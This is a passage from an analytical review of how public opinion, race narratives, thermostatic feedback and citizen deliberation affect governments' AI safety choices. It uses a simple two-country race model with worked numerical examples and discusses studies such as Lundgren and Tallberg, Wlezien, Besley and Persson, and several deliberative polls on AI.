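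Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education levels, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 who had none of these. The effect of safety on choices was 8.5 points smaller among the elite. If governments listen mostly to such people, the weighted sum gives a lower D than a poll of the whole public would suggest. The elite also more strongly preferred government to firms as the regulator, so they were not simply on the industry's side. This comparison was exploratory, and well-paid professionals are a different group from ministers or AI executives.

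The survey cannot supply a value for D. A 12-point effect shows which option people tend to prefer when they have to choose, but not how much innovation they would give up to avoid a disaster. The survey also covers ordinary harms such as job losses and surveillance, not just catastrophic ones.

According to Lundgren and Tallberg, the American approach to AI is the least consistent with what citizens, including Americans, want. The weighted sum can explain this gap if developers have a large share of the weight. But the same gap would appear if voters leaned towards safety but rarely voted on it, or if officials shared voters' values but thought a rival left them no choice.

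### Why one survey cannot show that preferences are endogenous

People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to harm them personally preferred safety more strongly. Lundgren and Tallberg infer that public preferences are likely to be "dynamic and endogenous to AI development itself", changing as people experience what AI does. They compare this with nuclear power, where public opinion has responded strongly to accidents. The inference is plausible, but their own evidence can't establish it.

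The experiment randomly varied the proposals, so it can show that a proposal's aim affects people's choices. It did not vary how risky people thought AI was. Cautious people may both see more danger in AI and prefer safer rules, in which case new developments in AI might change neither. People who already favour regulation may also come to see AI as risky because that fits their politics. The researchers list as a limitation that they questioned everyone only once, so they could not observe preferences changing.

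Even if AI incidents make people want stricter rules, the incidents may change only people's beliefs about the danger, not D. A survey could separate the two by following the same people over several years and asking both how likely they think a disaster is and how much they would sacrifice to avoid one. A cheaper option is to give randomly chosen respondents new information about risk and see which answers change.

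### Whether talk of a race creates one

A lobby can also try to change what voters and officials want or believe. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) finds both officials and companies arguing that countries must drop safety rules to win the AI race, an argument he calls the Regulation Sacrifice. At a 2025 summit in Paris, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. The same year, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters said the ban was needed to avoid losing to China, but it did not become law.

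Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, concluding that the story of China racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Rendall and colleagues agree that China is not obviously behaving, at least in public, as if it were in such a race. They add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which is odd for a government determined to win one. They compare the lobbying, much of which comes from technology companies, with past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The US Air Force's overestimate of Soviet missiles in the 1950s looks similar.

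In a model, the story's effect depends on which part people believe. The claim that China would use a victory to dominate the world should raise enmity, e, while the claim that China is already going fast changes only beliefs about the rival's speed. Those beliefs have a fairly small effect in the running example, where a much faster rival makes a developer speed up only slightly. Enmity matters more. Suppose two states have e = 0.5 and D = 1, so that both have a safety of 0.89. If a campaign in A raises its enmity to 1, A's safety falls to 0.83, and B's falls to 0.86 in response, although B's own values haven't changed. A race that began as a story in one country would then be partly real in both, which is what Rendall and colleagues fear.

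High enmity also makes desperate gambles acceptable. A state that would otherwise certainly lose to a safe rival will accept any risk of disaster below

e/(1 + D)

to win instead. With e = 1 and D = 1, that is a 50% risk. D would have to reach 9 to bring it down to 10%. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they could not accept falling behind. This doesn't require officials who are indifferent to disaster. With e = 1, anyone with D below 9 would do it.

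An obvious objection is that lobbyists may be describing enmity that already exists. The editors of Kreps and colleagues' collection expect the AI race to intensify along with the wider competition between the United States and China. The political scientist Graham Allison, whom Rendall and colleagues cite as an opponent, considers AI central to the fiercest great-power rivalry in history and thinks the United States can win.

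Both sides could be partly right, because being rivals and racing to superintelligence are different things. China could have a high e and still go slowly, which in the running example implies a high D. A government that doubted superintelligence was possible would also go slowly, since it would see nothing to race for. A government with a high D would probably stay cautious as the technology improved, whereas one that had only doubted superintelligence was possible might speed up quickly once it was convinced.

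The reply also does not answer Abiri, who accepts that AI raises real national security problems but argues that deregulation makes them worse. He claims that a lead gained through deregulation would not last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also claims that well-designed rules often help innovation, and that weaker oversight makes it easier for everyone to carry out cyberattacks and develop biological weapons. These claims are about consequences, so they could persuade a government with high enmity to regulate even if its enmity did not fall.

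Sarah Kreps defends speed on different grounds. She argues in the 2025 collection that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which states can't tell how close their rivals are to AGI, and that a faster, more open race might shorten it. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that the danger is speed, because competitors under pressure cut corners. The running example includes Brundage's mechanism but not the uncertainty Kreps describes, so it can't settle their disagreement.

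### What simulation games add

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing exercise that simulates an AI race between states. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games that they ran between 2020 and 2024. Teams play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, they choose policies and decide how to divide their AI research, and they can keep some of these choices secret.

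Companies almost always ended up racing when research was public. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. American elections disrupted long-term AI policy. Governments that acted firmly on safety early in a game sometimes turned to other goals later, much as the weighted sum predicts when public attention fades. In almost every game, at least one team pushed for safety, though sometimes it started only halfway through.

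These observations are weak evidence about real governments. The three people who reported them had also designed and run the game. They decided the results of players' actions, sometimes with dice, and they had detailed records for only 17 of the 43 games. They built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which makes the finding that governments react too slowly much less informative. Its main purpose was teaching, so they deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality.

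The players were also unusual. Most groups heard about the game by word of mouth, often through circles interested in AI risk, and at least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. People who already worry about AI may champion safety whatever role they are given. Players were mostly from Europe and the United States and were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders, so the fairly cautious way they played China is weak evidence of how its real leaders would act. Even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president from one party to playing a president from the other, which weakens the finding about elections.

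The games are more useful for suggesting what to put in a model than for estimating its numbers. For example, a modeller could represent the drift of attention after an early safety law by letting *a* fall slightly in each period without an incident, then look for the same pattern in real polls and budgets.

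## Letting public values change with policy and events

In the weighted-sum model, a government's safety objective could change while its voters' D stayed at 3. Voters can change too, perhaps partly because of government policy. A modeller who includes this effect has to decide its direction. If stricter policy makes people worry less, safety drifts back towards where it started, but if it makes them care more, safety keeps rising. This choice largely determines whether a temporary law has a lasting effect.

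The race models described so far leave public values fixed, so this section draws on research on public spending and climate policy. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Endogenous preference for non-market goods in carbon abatement decision* that even climate economists usually assume that preferences don't change. They cite an earlier observation that the success or failure of past climate policy partly shapes public opinion, and that standard models leave this feedback out.

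### The public as a thermostat

A thermostat calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops once it is warm enough. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, argues that the public responds to policy in much the same way. If P* is the level of policy the public would like and P is the level it has, its wish for more is

R = P* − P

R falls when the government does more, even if P* stays the same. Surveys nearly always measure R, because they ask whether the government is doing too much or too little.

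Wlezien tested this on American federal spending from 1977 to 1991. For each year, he subtracted the percentage of people who said the government spent too much on defence from the percentage who said it spent too little. He then compared changes in this net support for more spending with changes in defence appropriations, allowing for how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union. Each 1% increase in appropriations, after inflation, lowered net support by about 2.7 points. He had only 15 yearly observations, but the result barely changed when he left out the two years with the largest increases.

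The response was much weaker elsewhere. A 1% increase in total spending on five social programmes lowered net support by only 0.18 points. Except on welfare, people did not reliably respond to spending on the particular programme. Wlezien found little or no response on crime, foreign aid and space, and thinks people knew less about policy in those areas. *What moves (spending) mood?* (Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin, 2025) found a similar pattern in four social programmes up to 2019. People responded mainly to total social spending, but also to who was president. Net support for more spending was about 3 points lower under Democratic presidents, after allowing for government spending.

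The public therefore has to be able to see how policy is changing. Stuart Soroka and Wlezien find that television and newspaper coverage is a good signal of where national policy is heading, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022). But AI safety has no single budget for reporters to follow, and developers keep much of their safety work private. The public's response to AI policy is probably closer to its weak response on space than to its strong response on defence, at least until an accident or a major law dominates the news. People may also respond to the total amount of AI regulation. In that case, a popular law against deepfakes could reduce demand for rules on the most powerful systems without making those systems any safer.

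None of this requires anyone's values to change, because R is an induced preference that depends on current policy. But P* can also change. In Wlezien's data, the amount the public wanted to spend grew by roughly 4% to 8% a year in real terms. Growing dislike of the Soviet Union also raised the preferred level of defence spending there and reduced support for social spending. If fear of China works similarly, it could raise enmity and lower the demand for AI safety at the same time, so a modeller should be cautious about treating e and D as independent.

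### A thermostat in the running example

Suppose that public pressure makes each government's D settle at 5x, with e = 1. Since s = 1 − x, this is the same as D = 5(1 − s), which is Wlezien's equation with a preferred safety level of 1, multiplied by 5 to convert public pressure into the government's D. The equation for speed becomes

x = 1/(3 + 10x)

The solution is x = 0.20, so D = 1 and s = 0.80. If the public takes one period to react and starts with no concern, safety goes from 0.67 to 0.84, then 0.78, then 0.81, and settles at 0.80. In this example, the swings die out however strongly the public reacts. Safety never reaches the level of 1 that people want, because the pressure fades as safety gets closer to it.

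Now suppose a treaty halves enmity.

| Assumption about D | Safety at e = 1 | Safety at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Settles at 5x | 0.80 | 0.87 |

When the race becomes less dangerous, the public relaxes and D falls to about 0.66, which cancels nearly a quarter of the improvement that the fixed model predicts. This thermostatic response also limits losses in safety. If the treaty then collapsed and enmity returned to 1, safety would fall back to 0.80, compared with 0.77 if D had stayed at 0.66.

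The thermostat works less well if people misjudge the danger. If a reassuring but ineffective law makes them think safety is 0.1 higher than it is, D becomes 5(x − 0.1), and safety settles at 0.77 instead of 0.80. Safety would also settle at 0.77 if people judged the danger correctly but were content with a safety level of 0.9, so a modeller couldn't tell from the outcome alone whether the public was misinformed or less demanding.

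### How green values and green technology spread together

Besley and Persson (2022), in *The Political Economics of Green Transitions*, model a society that might move from polluting "brown" products to clean "green" ones. People with green values get more out of green products and less out of brown ones. People with brown values don't care how a product was made. Pollution harms everyone equally. Each period has three steps:

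1. People buy products. The larger the share of people with green values, h, the more green products and the fewer brown ones they buy.
2. Each firm chooses its technology for the next period. Green production costs more, and some firms find it harder to switch than others. A firm switches if it expects enough green customers to cover the cost.
3. The next generation acquires its values. Children whose parents have the same values inherit them. Children of mixed couples are more likely to take up green values if they expect people with those values to be better off, which depends on how many green products will be on sale.

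The share h grows when people with green values can expect to be better off than others, and shrinks when they can expect to be worse off. More green consumers attract more green firms, and more green firms make green values more rewarding. Apart from very low values of h, at which no firm goes green, the advantage of holding green values is

kh − c

where c is a fixed disadvantage that comes from the higher cost of green production, and k is how quickly the advantage grows as the values spread. Green values die out if h starts below c/k and take over if it starts above. With invented values of c = 0.2 and k = 0.5, the critical share is 40%. A society that starts at 45% becomes entirely green, and one that starts at 35% becomes entirely brown, even though both have the same technology and the same costs. If pollution does enough damage, the second society is in a trap. It would be better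 off with a green transition, but its firms and families are moving away from one.

As in Bowles's model of cultural traits, values themselves spread here, and not just conduct.

### Why elected governments may not fix it

Besley and Persson then add two parties that compete in every period by proposing taxes and subsidies. Both want only to win, so they court the same swing voters and propose the same policy, which makes buyers of brown products pay for the damage that pollution does now. This policy lowers the critical share. If the damage is large enough compared with the extra cost of green production, the transition happens from any starting point.

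Voters are also parents, and they want the government to improve their children's future. The parties want to do this too but can't, because firms and families choose their next technology and values according to the taxes they expect in the next period, which the next government will set. Today's tax changes only what people buy today. Besley and Persson's example of a broken commitment is President Trump's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement, which President Obama had signed. In a later presentation of the model, Besley and Persson (2024) say that this inability to commit can keep a society in the trap, and that a society that does escape does so too slowly.

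A society can fall into this trap even when everyone foresees the danger. Suppose the critical share is 40% today but will fall to 25% in a few decades, when pollution becomes much more harmful and taxes rise to match. A society where 35% of people have green values would make the transition if the higher taxes began now. But parties tax only current damage, so the share of people with green values declines in the meantime. If it has fallen to 20% by the time taxes rise, the transition never happens.

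The critical share also rises if brown firms are better organised to lobby than green ones, and falls if activists raise brown firms' costs, although the parties partly offset this by cutting the brown tax. If people with green values also want heavier taxes on pollution, the tax rises as their numbers grow, which creates a second self-reinforcing loop.

Unlike a tax, a grant to firms that adopt green technology directly changes which technology firms will have in the next period. Today's government can therefore influence the future without binding its successor. In the 2024 presentation, such a grant removes the trap whenever the transition is clearly desirable.

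A policy can also build support for itself without changing people's values. Jaakkola, van der Ploeg and Venables (2023) note that carbon pricing is unpopular when most people live in energy-inefficient buildings far from work. Once people have insulated their homes or moved closer to their jobs, the same tax costs them less, and they have less reason to oppose it. A law's growing popularity is therefore weak evidence that values have changed.

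### What carries over to AI safety

The commitment problem applies most directly to AI. A government that promises strict AI rules in five years can't stop the next government from dropping them, and developers who plan several years ahead will respond to the rules they expect. The closing trap example also fits AI well, since the worst harms would probably come from future systems. If the public loses interest while AI is mostly harmless, that interest may be hard to win back when the danger grows. The result about grants suggests funding things that would outlast a change of government, such as testing tools and trained inspectors.

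The part of the model that depends on consumers is harder to apply to AI. Besley and Persson's consumers buy green products because they care how goods are made, but buyers of AI can't easily tell which developers are careful. Besley and Persson also assume that each firm is too small to affect the overall outcome, but a frontier AI developer is large enough to campaign for the public values that suit it.

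Timing is a bigger problem. In *Escaping the Climate Trap?*, which uses an earlier version of the model, Besley and Persson (2020) admit that a single period stands for an election cycle, the time needed to innovate and the gap between generations. That simplification may be tolerable for climate change, but AI developers release several models between elections, and a generation takes about 25 years. If values changed only as children replaced their parents, a model of a five-year race could sensibly hold them fixed. The feedback between policy and values matters for AI only if adults change their values within a few years, perhaps after an accident, and the model has no mechanism for that.

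Besley and Persson also model one country dealing with its own pollution, so their model contains nothing like enmity. In their main version, the damage lasts only as long as the production that causes it, so a society that makes the transition late still gets the full benefit from then on. That would not be true after an irreversible AI disaster.

### A tipping point in the running example

A simple rule adds this kind of self-reinforcement to the running example. Suppose people who have lived with careful AI development come to expect it. Each government's D is 4 if its own country's safety was at least 0.85 in the previous period, and 0 otherwise. Enmity is 1.

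If D is 0, safety is 0.67, which is too low to raise D, so D stays at 0. If D is 4, safety is 0.91, which is high enough to keep D at 4. If the two countries start at 0.67 and agree to a rule that requires safety of 0.85 for one period, D rises to 4, and safety stays at 0.91 after the rule expires. A rule that required 0.84 would have no lasting effect, even if it ran for ten periods. A brief improvement in relations could have the same effect as the 0.85 rule. If enmity fell to 0.35 for one period, safety would just reach 0.85, and the higher level would last even after full enmity returned.

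The outcome is different if only country A adopts the rule. A's D rises to 4 in the next period, but B is still racing. A now dreads a disaster and faces a less careful rival, so it has an extra reason to try to win. It chooses a safety level of 0.84, just below the threshold that would keep its public concerned. Its D drops back to 0, and both countries return to 0.67. A threshold of 0.83 would have let A keep its new values, so the failure depends on the exact threshold. But a fast rival always makes it harder for one country to keep such values.

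The safe situation is fragile for the same reason. Suppose both countries have a safety level of 0.91, and for one term a new government in A ignores the public's concern and acts as if D were 0. A's safety falls to 0.73 and B's to 0.84. Both are now below 0.85, so both publics lose their concern, and the two countries return to 0.67 permanently.

Good evidence supports the thermostat, at least for defence spending, whereas the tipping rule is invented to show how the mechanism works. The two can also operate together. A strict law might immediately satisfy some of the public's demand, lowering R, while slowly raising P*, the level of safety people regard as normal. Pollsters who ask only whether AI rules should be stricter can't separate these effects. They would also need to ask what level of risk people would accept.

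### Policies that change the values they rely on

Mattauch, Hepburn and colleagues argue in *The economics of climate change with endogenous preferences* (2022) that public campaigns against smoking and drink-driving succeeded partly because people's preferences changed, and that climate policies can have similar effects. A carbon tax might strengthen people's concern for the environment (*crowding in*) or weaken it (*crowding out*). A government with a fixed emissions target then has to adjust the tax. Pizzo, Gravert and colleagues' *Carbon Taxes Crowd Out Climate Concern* (2024) provides some experimental evidence of crowding out among shoppers.

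In the running example, suppose two bitter rivals (e = 1) each have D = 0.5, which gives safety of 0.75. They want to reach 0.80 with a treaty that charges each of them a fee, m, per unit of speed. The equation is the same as for media pressure:

x = e/(e + 2 + 2D + 4m)

The fee they need depends on what it does to D.

| Effect of each unit of the fee on D | Fee needed | D with the fee | Safety after repeal, if D stays the same |
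|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Lowers D by 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Raises D by 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

If the fee crowds out concern in this way, it has to be twice as high as it would otherwise. A modeller who missed the effect would recommend a fee of 0.25 and get safety of 0.78. Repeal would then leave the countries less safe than if they had never tried the fee. If each unit of the fee lowered D by more than 2, a small fee would speed up the race. The size of the effect for AI is unknown, so a modeller should try several values and check whether the recommendation changes.

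Mattauch and colleagues make a similar point about infrastructure. When a city builds for walking and cycling, some residents come to prefer getting around that way, and an analyst who assumes fixed preferences will underestimate the benefit. Analysts could underestimate the benefit of AI safety infrastructure in the same way if engineers who get used to working with outside inspectors come to value them.

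### Judging a policy that changes values

Economists usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. If the policy changes those preferences, they have to decide whether to judge it by the old ones or the new ones. The tipping example shows how much this choice can matter. The table gives each country's payoff in the two situations.

| Values used to judge | Safety 0.67 | Safety 0.91 |
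|---|---|---|
| Old values (D = 0) | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| New values (D = 4) | −1.00 | 0.09 |

The safer situation is better under both sets of values. But an analyst who judged each situation by the values people hold in it would compare 0.33 with 0.09 and conclude that the rule had done harm. The apparent loss arises only because people now mind the remaining risk more.

Besley and Persson measure welfare by adding up people's utilities under the values they hold at the time. In their model, this method favours the green transition, partly because green values become more rewarding as green products spread. They acknowledge that a policy's effect on the current generation's perceived welfare is likely to be a poor guide, and that people who will have green preferences in the future have no say in current policy. They call this a complicated economic and philosophical problem that deserves more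 study.

The old and new values can also rank the two situations differently. Suppose slower development delays useful AI, and each country loses 0.2 as a result. By the old values, the safer situation is now worth 0.25, which is worse than 0.33. By the new values, it is worth −0.11, still much better than −1. People in each situation would prefer to stay where they are, as they would for any loss between about 0.12 and 1.09.

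Mattauch and Hepburn (2016) consider two responses to this problem. One is to judge policies by substantive criteria that don't depend on what people currently want. For AI, these might include deaths avoided or diseases cured, though someone would still have to decide how to weigh them. The other is to look for fundamental preferences that stay the same while more superficial ones change. This is close to Stigler and Becker's approach, and it works best when the apparent change in values is really a change in belief. If people worry more about AI because they have learned that it is more dangerous than they thought, there is a good case for using their later, better-informed judgement. That reasoning doesn't apply if a misleading campaign caused the worry.

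Some people object that a government should not change its citizens' values. Researchers writing for Brave New Europe reply that preferences will form regardless, and that without public debate and democratic control, special interests may shape them for their own benefit. This is a reasonable answer for AI, where developers already have the money and the motive to influence what people want. But it justifies a policy only if the government is willing to publicly defend the policy's effects on values.

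## Adding deliberation and separating it from bargaining

Public debate may help stop governments and companies from shaping people's values for their own benefit, but debate can change values too. Someone who spends a weekend discussing AI rules with strangers might come away caring more about harm to others. She might instead learn only that AI systems fail more often than she thought, or give in to the most confident person at the table. A model that includes deliberation has to distinguish these possibilities because they have different effects on safety investment after the meeting.

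### Whether talk changes what people want

*The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986) attributes a view of politics to social choice theory, the formal study of how to combine individual preferences into a decision. In this view, people have fixed and opposing private interests, the act that matters is the secret vote, and the goal is the best compromise. The weighted sum in the running example models politics this way. The alternative is to see politics as a forum, where people have to argue in public and may change their preferences as they do.

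Elster writes, "By speaking with the voice of reason, one is also exposing oneself to reason." For example, a lobbyist for an AI developer may privately want lighter rules because they would make him richer. That reason would persuade nobody at a public meeting, so he argues that lighter rules would be good for everyone. If he does this often enough, he may start to judge rules by whether they are good for everyone.

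The philosopher Jürgen Habermas similarly distinguished strategic action, in which people influence each other through threats and offers, from talk that aims at mutual understanding, in which only the better argument should persuade them. He meant this second kind of talk as a standard for judging real discussions, which usually fall short of it. Bargaining is strategic action because a company can win concessions by threatening to move a data centre abroad, even if the government thinks the company is wrong.

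Agreement alone doesn't show whether a group deliberated or bargained. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, a study inspired by Habermas, tested whether a language model could write a statement that a whole group would endorse. People might endorse such a statement because the discussion persuaded them, or because the wording is vague enough to offend nobody.

Przeworski is more sceptical about deliberation. He argues that people who disagree about a policy mostly disagree about what it would do, so discussion changes their beliefs about consequences but not their deeper goals. He also warns that speakers with something to gain can persuade listeners of things that are against the listeners' own interests. Landwehr, in *Rational Choice, Deliberative Democracy, And Preference Transformation*, argues that rational choice theorists pay too little attention to how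 people form preferences, while deliberative theorists tend to reduce preferences to beliefs and overlook stable interests. For example, discussion would not remove the financial interest of an executive whose wealth is in company shares.

### Beliefs, values and the question itself

The simplest effect to model is a changed belief about risk. In the running example, the chance that the winner's system causes a disaster equals its speed. Suppose both states come to believe that it is h times the speed. The equilibrium speed becomes

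x = e/(h(e + 2 + 2D))

With e = 1 and D = 0, learning that AI is twice as dangerous (h = 2) raises safety investment from 0.67 to 0.83. Raising D from 0 to 1.5 would have the same effect. Even executives who count no harm beyond losing the prize respond to evidence about risk, because they would lose the prize in a disaster. If a later study showed that the danger had not doubled, their safety investment would fall back to 0.67, whereas executives who had instead come to care more about harm would stay at 0.83.

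Deliberation can also change the result of a vote even when nobody's D or estimate of the danger has changed. For example, three legislators might have to choose between a pause in training, compulsory audits and no new rules.

| Legislator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause | Audits | No rules |
| 2 | Audits | No rules | Pause |
| 3 | No rules | Pause | Audits |

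Two of the three prefer a pause to audits, two prefer audits to no rules, and two prefer no rules to a pause. Whatever they choose, a majority would rather have something else. This happens because Legislator 3 sees the choice as all or nothing and ranks audits last. If her colleagues convince her that the question is how strict to be, with audits in the middle, she will rank audits second. Audits then beat both alternatives, although all three legislators still have different first choices.

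Preferences like these are *single-peaked*. The options can be placed on one line, and each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black proved in the 1940s that majority cycles cannot arise when everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same line. Unanimity would also prevent cycles, but List points out that it isn't necessary.

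*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2012) tested whether discussion has this effect, using data from Deliberative Polls. In these polls, organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefings, small-group discussions and time with experts, and then survey them again. The paper measures the largest share of participants whose rankings fit on a single line. In the example with the legislators, this share rises from two-thirds to 100%.

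Participants moved closer to single-peakedness. In the version published in 2013, List and colleagues report that the increase was larger on low-salience issues, those that mattered less in public debate, and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. The increase was not just a by-product of people coming to agree on the answer. The comparison between better and worse deliberators is weaker evidence than an experiment, because people who discuss things well may differ in other ways. AI has become much more prominent, so the effect may be smaller for AI now than it would have been a few years ago.

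This kind of agreement makes no difference in the running example, because everyone's preferences over speed are already single-peaked, whatever their D. It matters once a modeller adds a second policy, such as liability or a limit on computing power, and lets people vote on combinations.

### The same outcome with and without persuasion

Suppose each government answers to AI executives, who have D = 0 and 75% of the weight, and to citizens, who have D = 4 and the other 25%. Everyone has e = 1. Each government's D is therefore 1, and safety is 0.80. The table shows what might happen if both states held a public forum on AI.

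| After the forum | Executives' D | Citizens' D | Citizens' weight | Safety s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0 | 4 | 25% | 0.80 |
| Executives become more concerned | 1 | 4 | 25% | 0.85 |
| Citizens become less concerned | 0 | 2 | 25% | 0.75 |
| Citizens gain power | 0 | 4 | 50% | 0.86 |
| Everyone agrees | 1 | 1 | 25% | 0.80 |

Safety rises by almost the same amount when executives change their minds as when citizens gain power and nobody changes their mind. The results would be identical if the citizens' weight rose to 44% instead of 50%, so a rise in safety alone doesn't show that deliberation worked. Safety also stays at 0.80 when everyone changes their mind and reaches full agreement, so deliberation can succeed without changing the outcome.

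Once everyone has D = 1 and fully agrees, safety stays at 0.80 whoever is in power after the next election. Before the forum, it would fall to 0.67 if executives gained all the weight and rise to 0.91 if citizens did.

Repeated surveys could help distinguish persuasion from power, as they could for voters, but only if people answer in private. Otherwise, bargainers may pretend to be convinced, and people under pressure may say they agree. A researcher could also wait until the citizens lose their extra bargaining weight. Safety would then return to 0.80 if power had produced the increase, but stay at 0.85 if the executives had changed their minds.

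In Colorado, members of the public deliberated about an AI law while organised interests negotiated over it. The original law required companies using high-risk AI systems to manage the risk of discrimination, assess the systems' impact and notify consumers before important decisions, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 Deliberative Poll in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the law's proposals. The lab compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people.

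A control group helps to separate the effect of discussion from the effect of news. If, after an accident, support for audits rose from 60% to 66% among people who stayed at home and from 60% to 70% among participants, only 4 of the participants' 10 points would be due to taking part. But with samples the size of Colorado's, researchers can reliably detect only fairly large changes.

The negotiations took place in a working group that included rights and labour groups. TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) reported that the working group argued over liability, appeals and definitions, then unanimously agreed on a new framework. Colorado later narrowed the law. Unanimous support doesn't show that anyone's values changed, since each group may have preferred the deal to what it expected without one. A modeller could represent those talks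 with fixed objectives and different weights.

### What people concluded after deliberating about AI

A citizens' assembly on AI met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. Its 40 members spent four days hearing experts, choosing issues and drafting proposals, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). They asked for a federal AI office and for legislation with an independent body to audit the practices of companies and other users. The 39 members who completed an exit questionnaire reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before, a statistically significant shift.

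People can therefore think better of AI and still want strict oversight. The shift doesn't imply a lower D, because participants may have come to expect larger benefits or to think that oversight would reduce the danger. The questionnaire covered only participants, so it can't show whether other people's views changed over the same period. Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues did use a control group in an experiment on AI in decision-making, summarised in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. Participants who had learned more about specific uses of AI were more supportive of it overall.

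An assembly's recommendations are poor evidence that its members changed their minds. In a survey of 734 residents before the Swiss assembly, 70% already wanted public authorities to keep AI development under strict control. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reported that an Irish citizens' jury of 24 people called for strong legislation on AI in healthcare, but the jurors might have said the same on the first day.

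*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports participants' opinions before and after a workshop on AI regulation held in December 2024 by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese project for public participation. On average, participants went from slightly opposing the idea that governments should prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes (−0.17) to clearly favouring it (0.69). An index of consensus rose only from 0.41 to 0.43, so they seem to have moved in the same direction without getting much closer. The index rose from 0.44 to 0.47 on holding developers accountable for harm from AI content. Only 30% of participants changed their opinion on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry.

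Meta's earlier forums had larger samples. In 2023, it consulted 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about AI chatbots, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that the views of chatbot users and non-users moved closer together. Another forum had about 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of about 1,000, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*.

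These results give reason to doubt that deliberation always makes citizens more cautious, and the row of the table in which they become less concerned is quite plausible. But the exercises mostly dealt with everyday uses of AI, so, like Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, they can't supply a value for D.

### What developers did with the results

*Big tech driven deliberative projects*, by Malkin and Alnemr, reviews projects based on deliberative democracy that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each commissioned. In November 2025, Meta and five other companies, including Microsoft and Cohere, took part in a forum on AI agents, systems that plan and act for their users. At the forum, which Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* describes, 503 people from the United States and India read briefings, questioned experts and talked in small groups. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks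 and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were open to those too if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve the final action.

Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said afterwards that the results underlined the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which the company already focused on. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the findings and calls for more public consultation, but mentions no product that Meta changed because of them. The companies might change their products later, but so far these public responses give a modeller no reason to raise either company's D or the weight it gives to citizens.

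OpenAI was more specific about what it did, but its exercise involved much less deliberation. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible AI responses to prompts and explained their choices. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a language model applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI used the disagreements to identify possible changes to the Model Spec. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility.

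Participants judged the responses without weighing trade-offs between principles, and OpenAI didn't check its final proposals with them. Staff discussed the results later, inside the company, and weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that didn't show up in the rankings. OpenAI also said it was less likely to change rules that stood higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy. In the running example, citizens would have some weight, but the company would decide how much and on which questions.

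The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* makes a stronger claim, saying that the organisation's public evaluations of AI models influenced model tuning, safety decisions and release planning in 2025. This is the organisation's own account, and developers may have had other reasons for the same decisions.

In these projects, members of the public took part in the discussions and the companies received the results. The projects therefore provide little evidence about whether executives would change their own values if they had to argue with citizens as equals. In the table, that change in values raises safety to 0.85.

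### Group pressure and framing

Psychologists have found that like-minded people tend to become more extreme after talking to each other, an effect called *group polarisation*. In the running example, citizens who talked only to each other might raise their D from 4 to 6. The government's D would then be 1.5 and safety would rise to 0.83, even if nobody understood the risks any better.

Organisers of Deliberative Polls can reply that they recruit mixed groups, use moderators and provide balanced briefings. The gap between users and non-users narrowed in Meta's 2023 forum, which supports their reply. But the gap would also narrow if people were giving in to pressure, so this evidence is inconclusive.

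*Beyond Polarization* (2026) shows how difficult it is to tell deliberation and bargaining apart. It uses data from three large events on Stanford's online platform, including the 2023 forum. Two had control groups, but the researchers couldn't clearly match what participants said to the survey questions. The third allowed this matching but had no control group. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of taking part in the first two events and study how participants influenced each other in the third, but they couldn't do both for the same people.

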